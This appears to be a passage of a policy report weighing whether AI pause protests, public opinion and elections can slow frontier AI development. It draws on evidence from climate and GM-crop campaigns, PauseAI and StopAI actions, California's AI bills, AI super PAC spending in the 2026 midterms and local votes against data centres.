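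Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, which makes a coincidence less likely. But everyone in Britain could see the news, so there was no unexposed control group. The researchers also found signs of polarisation, and they attributed a rise in support for climate policies to the COP27 climate summit, held at the time.

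Radical protesters can help moderate groups while reducing support for their own. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments in which people judged disruptive climate activists more immoral than moderate ones and supported the disruptive group less. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, a later British study, reports a gain in support for climate policy but a less welcome result on whether people saw themselves as environmentalists. The researchers judged the activism probably beneficial overall. When they polled twelve colleagues, six leaned towards giving policy support more weight, one leaned the other way, and five thought it was too uncertain to say.

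The climate result is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. Friends of the Earth had been well known for decades before Just Stop Oil existed, whereas few people could tell PauseAI from StopAI, a more confrontational American group. The benefit in the climate case also went to the moderate organisation and its demands. If disruptive AI protest increased public support for groups that want safety testing, it might do little to bring about a pause.

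### The campaign against genetically modified crops

Supporters of AI protest sometimes point to Europe's campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops. In the mid-1980s most Europeans knew little about the technology. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several governments banned crops that the EU had approved, supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products, and from 1999 the EU approved no new GM crops for several years.

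Activists achieved this against rich companies, even though GM food had caused no disaster. Their protests were often small. Some activists dressed as superheroes to occupy offices of Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, and others protested naked at a world food summit. Outside events helped them, especially mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, although neither had much to do with GM crops. AI campaigners may have had a similar moment in September 2026. After Coxon's warning about extinction and reports of AI agents hacking companies, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026).

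GM campaigners had advantages that AI campaigners lack. They had allies in government, including Green parties, while some individual legislators but no major government support an AI pause. Shoppers could avoid GM food at almost no cost, and a handful of supermarket chains could remove it from most of the market. More than a billion people now use AI, many for free. Its developers have been willing to lose money for years to build better systems, so a boycott would have to be enormous to matter.

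The campaign also failed to stop the technology elsewhere. By 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on less than 100,000 hectares, and American farmers on more than 70 million. Europeans who didn't want to eat GM food could count that as a success. But stopping development only in Europe would do little to protect Europeans from superintelligence, which could kill them wherever a company built it. Most scientists also consider approved GM foods as safe as conventional ones, so the campaign changed policy without clearly reducing a danger.

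### PauseAI's marches

The first PauseAI protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, had two participants. On 28 February 2026 the group and its allies marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, demanding that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people. Pull the Plug, a co-organiser that focuses on AI's present harms, estimated 500. A volunteer wrote of "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026). Miller, PauseAI UK's director, thinks the two main groups brought about the same number of people.

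According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Fournes told the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI should slow down. A Belgian study offers some support for his approach. Wouters and Walgrave (2017) showed politicians fictional news stories about protests and found that the size of a protest and the unity of its message influenced them most. A mixed crowd can easily repeat a shared demand to slow down, although it is much vaguer than a demand for a treaty.

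On 21 November PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, this time calling for an international treaty. The turnout is uncertain. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, from the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, and *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) both give a figure of about 1,000. The Turkish news agency Anadolu, which interviewed marchers, reported only "hundreds" in *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. Even 1,000 would be at most one in twenty of the people who had signed up in September. Two weeks later, hundreds of people joined a separate march organised by Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug.

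PauseAI UK has said that its protests double in size about every seven months, and it imagines a future march of a million people. From 1,000, a million is about ten doublings away, which at that rate would take nearly six years. The two marches of 2026 are consistent with very different rates:

| Assumed turnout in February and November | Time to double | Time from November to reach a million |
|---|---|---|
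| 150 (PauseAI's half of the march) and 1,000 | 3 months | under 3 years |
| 300 and 1,000 | 5 months | 4 years |
| 300 and 500 | 12 months | 11 years |

Miller has said that people should not take the seven-month figure literally. He notes that turnout depends heavily on the organisers' effort, and that one protest in early 2025 was small because he was busy. His hope for a million marchers depends on a serious but survivable AI disaster, after which PauseAI would be ready to organise a frightened public. One critic put the chance of that whole scenario at about 0.5%, multiplying a 50% chance of continued growth by 10% for a disaster and 10% for a government response. Miller replied that a disaster was about 30% likely and would itself make a response much more likely. Neither estimate has much data behind it, but Miller is right that the critic should not have treated the disaster and the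 response as independent.

### The campaign against Google DeepMind

PauseAI UK's clearest result came from a narrower campaign. In 2024, Google and other developers signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. In June 2025, PauseAI members protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking those commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. An open letter signed by more than 60 British politicians followed in August. TIME's report on the letter established that Google had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to the model before its release.

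A few months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. The campaign may have influenced that decision by making an embarrassing omission public. But Google may have planned to provide access anyway, and nobody outside the company knows. Early access lets government experts look for dangerous abilities, which helps somewhat against extinction risk, but the institute cannot block a release.

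### Blockades and hunger strikes

StopAI wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and uses civil disobedience to demand it. Since 2024 its members have repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of them. The defendants planned to argue necessity, the legal defence that a person may break a law to prevent a greater harm. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during a talk by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and served him with a subpoena to testify. That brought the group more attention than most of its blockades. The blockades could hardly slow OpenAI, because its staff can work elsewhere and its models train in distant data centres.

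Later that month StopAI said that one of its founders had assaulted another member who refused him access to money, and that the founder had renounced nonviolence. The group feared that he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees, so it warned the police and the companies. Wired reported that OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside. StopAI restated its commitment to nonviolence and cut ties with him.

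Guido Reichstadter, another StopAI activist, had begun a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in early September 2025. He wanted the company to stop racing to build superintelligence, and he fasted for about a month. In London, Michaël Trazzi, who had made a documentary about a Californian AI safety bill, began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind. He made a more modest demand, asking its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to halt work on more advanced models if the other leading developers did the same. Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons, and Denys Sheremet, who had joined him, continued for a little over two weeks.

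Neither company agreed. Google DeepMind told reporters that safety was a priority, without addressing the demand. In January 2026, an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, and he said he thought so. This is close to the principle Trazzi had asked him to accept, but there is no evidence that the strike prompted it, and Hassabis had previously said he would prefer slower progress. His statement also commits him to nothing until everyone else agrees. It could still help diplomats, because a treaty would be easier to propose if the companies had already said they would accept it.

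### What critics say about the activists

Several critics call the activists a doomsday cult. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who opposes most regulation of AI, wrote in 2023 that concern about AI risk had become a cult. Some campaigners do put high odds on catastrophe within a few years, a prediction that is hard to disprove before then. The label fits badly in other respects. PauseAI publishes its proposals, relies on outside researchers' arguments and accepts members with different views. Miller told Foot that he doesn't expect extinction, because he thinks people will see the danger and stop. One marcher volunteered to Anadolu that his fears sounded like science fiction.

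Others describe the alarm as manufactured. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get regulation that suited it. That theory does not explain the protesters, who regard Anthropic as part of the problem and went on hunger strike outside its office. The sign-ups of September 2026 also followed real incidents and a warning from inside the industry. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes opposition among artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren, most of whom have their own reasons to object. Nonprofits do pay to spread the message, though, as the Future of Life Institute does with its videos.

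The claim that billionaires fund the movement is partly true. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. In 2025 OpenAI, then in a lawsuit with Musk, subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it and asked about links to him. Encode, one of the recipients, said that Musk did not fund it. The marchers have far less money. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, all of which came from PauseAI's international organisation. In early 2026 it had funding only until the end of June, and about 20 volunteers gave it more than three hours a month. Large donations give opponents the argument that Leicht predicted, though they would not show that supporters were insincere.

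The most serious accusation is that warnings of extinction cause violence. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where police arrested him. Nobody was hurt. Federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old from Texas and said he had been carrying a document about the danger of human extinction from AI. He had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack, and some people in the technology industry blamed the activists' language for it.

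Prosecutors did not accuse any campaign of involvement, and PauseAI forbids violence. But the critics are right that a person who believes a company is about to kill everyone may come to see an attack on it as self-defence, even if everyone who taught him about the risk rejects violence. Organisers answer that a peaceful movement gives frightened people something useful to do and a community that may notice when one of them becomes dangerous. In November 2025, StopAI's members noticed this happening to one of their own and called the police.

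## Can voters outweigh the AI industry's money?

Politicians find an electorate much harder to ignore than a thousand marchers. Most Americans already say that AI is developing too fast, and in the closest races of November 2026, most Republicans backed by AI industry money lost. But few people based their votes on AI, and the measures that voters passed by the widest margins were about data centres.

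### What voters want and how much they care

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research institute, interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) says about 8 in 10 thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The interviews took place in the same month as Coxon's warning and the reports of AI agents hacking companies, so concern may have been temporarily high.

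Other pollsters have asked more directly about a pause, superintelligence and extinction, though less recently. YouGov has asked several times, and the Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll in 2025. Pew Research Center has asked about AI in general.

| Poll of US adults | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% in favour |
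| Pew, June 2025 (5,023 people) | Feelings about the growing use of AI in daily life | 50% more concerned than excited, 10% more excited than concerned |
| YouGov, mid-2025 | Concern that AI could end the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 (2,000 people) | Whether to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe, or never |

The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and people can easily agree that a technology should be safe without accepting the drawbacks of a treaty. YouGov told its respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for the pause. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked a more balanced question that year, support was 51%.

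These polls measure which side people take, but the issue has low salience, meaning that it matters little to people compared with other issues. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a monthly survey that lets people answer in their own words, 1% named the advancement of computers or technology in September 2026, compared with 17% for inflation and 26% for the government. Gallup has no separate category for AI, so some worries about it may appear under jobs or other headings. But the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities for the midterms, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

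Extinction's rank among worries about AI depends on how pollsters ask about it. AP-NORC's respondents rated human control about as highly as protecting workers, but "human control" can mean anything from preventing extinction to keeping a driver in a lorry. Fears about work are more concrete. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll, half of Americans feared that AI would put someone in their household out of a job. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried about their own job becoming obsolete, up 7 points in a year. When Rethink Priorities asked in 2023 which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction, only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. The share choosing AI has probably risen since.

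People who want to vote on AI have no obvious party to vote for. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

### Whether policy follows majority opinion

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known evidence that majorities have little power. Gilens and Page gathered 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the US government made each change within four years. Once they allowed for the views of affluent people and organised interest groups, the views of people on middle incomes had almost no separate effect.

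Critics replied that the middle class and the affluent usually want the same thing. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the same questions. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. The gap is small, but it does not show how much power business groups have when both income groups disagree with them.

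Gilens and Page also have a less disputed finding that matters more for AI. Even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. A few people can block a law at many points in American government, which favours those who want no change. This helped opponents of the federal moratorium in 2025, but it works against anyone who wants a pause, because AI development continues unless governments act.

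### How California weakened its AI safety bill

A 2024 California bill tested whether strong public support could overcome strong industry opposition. SB 1047, proposed by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

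The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill. Supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did the senior Democrat Nancy Pelosi. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would hurt universities and developers who share their models openly.

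Each side could cite a poll. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, described a bill that required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken precautions. In its August 2024 poll, 70% of Californians supported the bill and 13% opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told people that it would create a new regulator, could fine small startups tens of millions of dollars, and might drive jobs out of the state. In its poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. Few startups could spend $100 million training one model, so the Chamber's description was more misleading. But most respondents probably knew little about the bill beyond what the pollster had told them, and a legislator could reasonably doubt that either result would affect the next election.

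Both houses passed the bill by wide margins. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that it regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether models were used in risky settings. He also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. It is unclear from the message how much these arguments persuaded him and how much he was protecting an industry.

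Newsom then asked a group of experts co-led by Li to recommend an alternative. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Wiener built much of SB 53 around those ideas, Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) reports that 84% of New Yorkers had supported it in one poll. The legislature had passed a version that barred the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's law.

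| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Dropped | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Dropped | Not required |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | Dropped | Dropped |
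| Fines | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

Public opinion cannot explain why SB 53 succeeded where SB 1047 failed, since polls by supporters of regulation found large majorities in favor both times. Experts had negotiated a new version of the bill that the governor could accept, and the industry fought it less hard. Public support may still have helped by giving Wiener a reason to try again and Newsom a reason to sign something. The two laws that survived let outsiders see more of what companies do, which could expose a danger in time, but neither kept the provision that might have stopped a dangerous release.

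### Two networks of AI money

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks of super PACs, US political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. One, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The network supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws.

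Public First wants stronger safeguards and wants state laws to stay in force until federal rules are robust. Much of its support comes from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. The company gave an associated nonprofit $20 million on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, says it had already raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations. Because some AI industry money supports stronger safeguards, voters who want to resist the industry's money have to decide which companies they oppose.

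The networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, which was probably the sensible place to spend it. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising in general elections changed almost nobody's choice of candidate. Persuasion works better in a primary because all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't use party to choose between them.

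### The race against Alex Bores

The largest share of that money went to the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where Bores was running for Congress. Leading the Future announced in November 2025, before Hochul had signed the RAISE Act, that it would target him. It eventually spent more than $8.1 million against him.

Estimates of the spending on Bores's side vary. Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks implies about $13 million from Public First, while Stan estimates Public First's spending at about $15 million. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million of his own money. Leading the Future accused Bores's allies of spending $21 million through five super PACs.

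Bores came second to Assemblymember Micah Lasher, so Leading the Future could claim to have kept its main target out of Congress. But Bores's allies had outspent the group, and Lasher had also supported the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) quotes Carson as saying before the vote, "We win either way". His comment also makes it harder to argue that voters missed a chance to defeat the industry.

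Lasher also had the advantage of endorsements from the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg (Nichols, 2026, *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*). The other candidates included a grandson of President Kennedy and a prominent critic of Trump. Voters who cared about AI could choose between Bores and Lasher, and other voters had plenty of other reasons to prefer a candidate.

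The money may matter more for its effect on other politicians. Alyssa Cass, who worked with Bores's campaign, said the industry wanted to show Congress that regulating it meant "complete political destruction". A legislator in another state might well conclude that writing an AI law would draw $8 million in attack ads. She might also notice that it brought Bores at least $13 million in help, though she could not count on the same.

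### The midterms

Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections but became much more cautious after New York. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

Spending on safe seats can buy goodwill from the winners, and it makes a super PAC look more powerful than it is. The cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network, which Leading the Future took as its model, won about 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that this win rate is weak evidence of its power, because Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

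In competitive general-election races, technology money did badly. The day after the vote, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve such races with a result, and the candidates whom cryptocurrency and AI groups supported had lost nine. But $64 million of the $74.7 million on the losing side was cryptocurrency money in Ohio's Senate race, which says little about AI. The AI groups' own results in close races, mostly from White's figures, follow party lines:

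| Race | Candidate whom AI money helped | Group and amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham, Republican | Leading the Future, $4.1–4.8 million | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Mike Rogers, Republican | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Susan Collins, Republican | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Lost |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Rhett Marques, Republican | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | Lost |
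| North Carolina's 1st District | Laurie Buckhout, Republican | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts, Republican | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | Won |
| Colorado's 8th District | Manny Rutinel, Democrat | Public First, $600,000 against his opponent | Won |

If voters had been punishing opponents of regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. But Marques lost, and Fortune found that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. A national swing to the Democrats explains these losses more simply. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, including a Senate seat in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000. Other rich donors also did badly. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost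 in Texas and that two billionaires lost their own races.

South Carolina is the best case for the view that AI hurt Republicans. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and led by about 51% to 47% with 86% of the vote counted, according to Raw Story's *Stunning upset in deep red South Carolina* (2026). Trump had won the state by 18 points two years earlier, so the margin moved about 22 points. But Graham was an unusual candidate. Trump had appointed her to the seat after her brother, Lindsey Graham, died, and then backed her for the nomination, according to Silverman and Frank's *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock* (2026). The nickname may have helped Andrews, but nobody can separate its effect from those of Trump, the family name and the national swing.

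Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win, and many of them clearly expected it to. In Texas, the new senator, James Talarico, wants to end a tax exemption for data centres. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called for a moratorium on building them, according to Ruddock (2026) in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. A proper test of Chow's claim would compare these Democrats with similar ones who ignored data centres. Smith (2026) says in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign.

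Whatever caused the result, it could still change AI policy. Smith thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. According to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026), Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives many subpoenas. But Trump opposes slowing AI down and can veto bills, and Democrats are far short of the two-thirds majorities they would need to override him.

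### Votes against data centres

Local ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think, because they carry no party label. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 41 measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. Voters took the restrictive side in all but one. Five Ohio towns, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright, and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Some Illinois measures were only advisory.

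The national swing cannot explain 40 results out of 41. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans wanted a temporary ban on new data centres, far more than vote Democratic there. The towns are not typical, though, because residents are most likely to force a vote where opposition is already strong.

These bans could in principle affect extinction risk, because developers need enormous data centres to train the most capable models. Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, is designed to use about 1,000 megawatts, 40 times the limit those four towns set. But a developer that Piqua turns away can build in another county, state or country. A few dozen local bans will probably raise costs and cause delays without changing which models developers build. Bans across many states could slow American developers noticeably, which might give safety researchers more time or help foreign competitors catch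 up.

Voters' reasons for opposing data centers also matter, because those reasons determine what would satisfy them. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land and noise. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution. None of the three mentions extinction. A company that paid for its own clean power and built far from any town could meet most of these objections and still train the same model.
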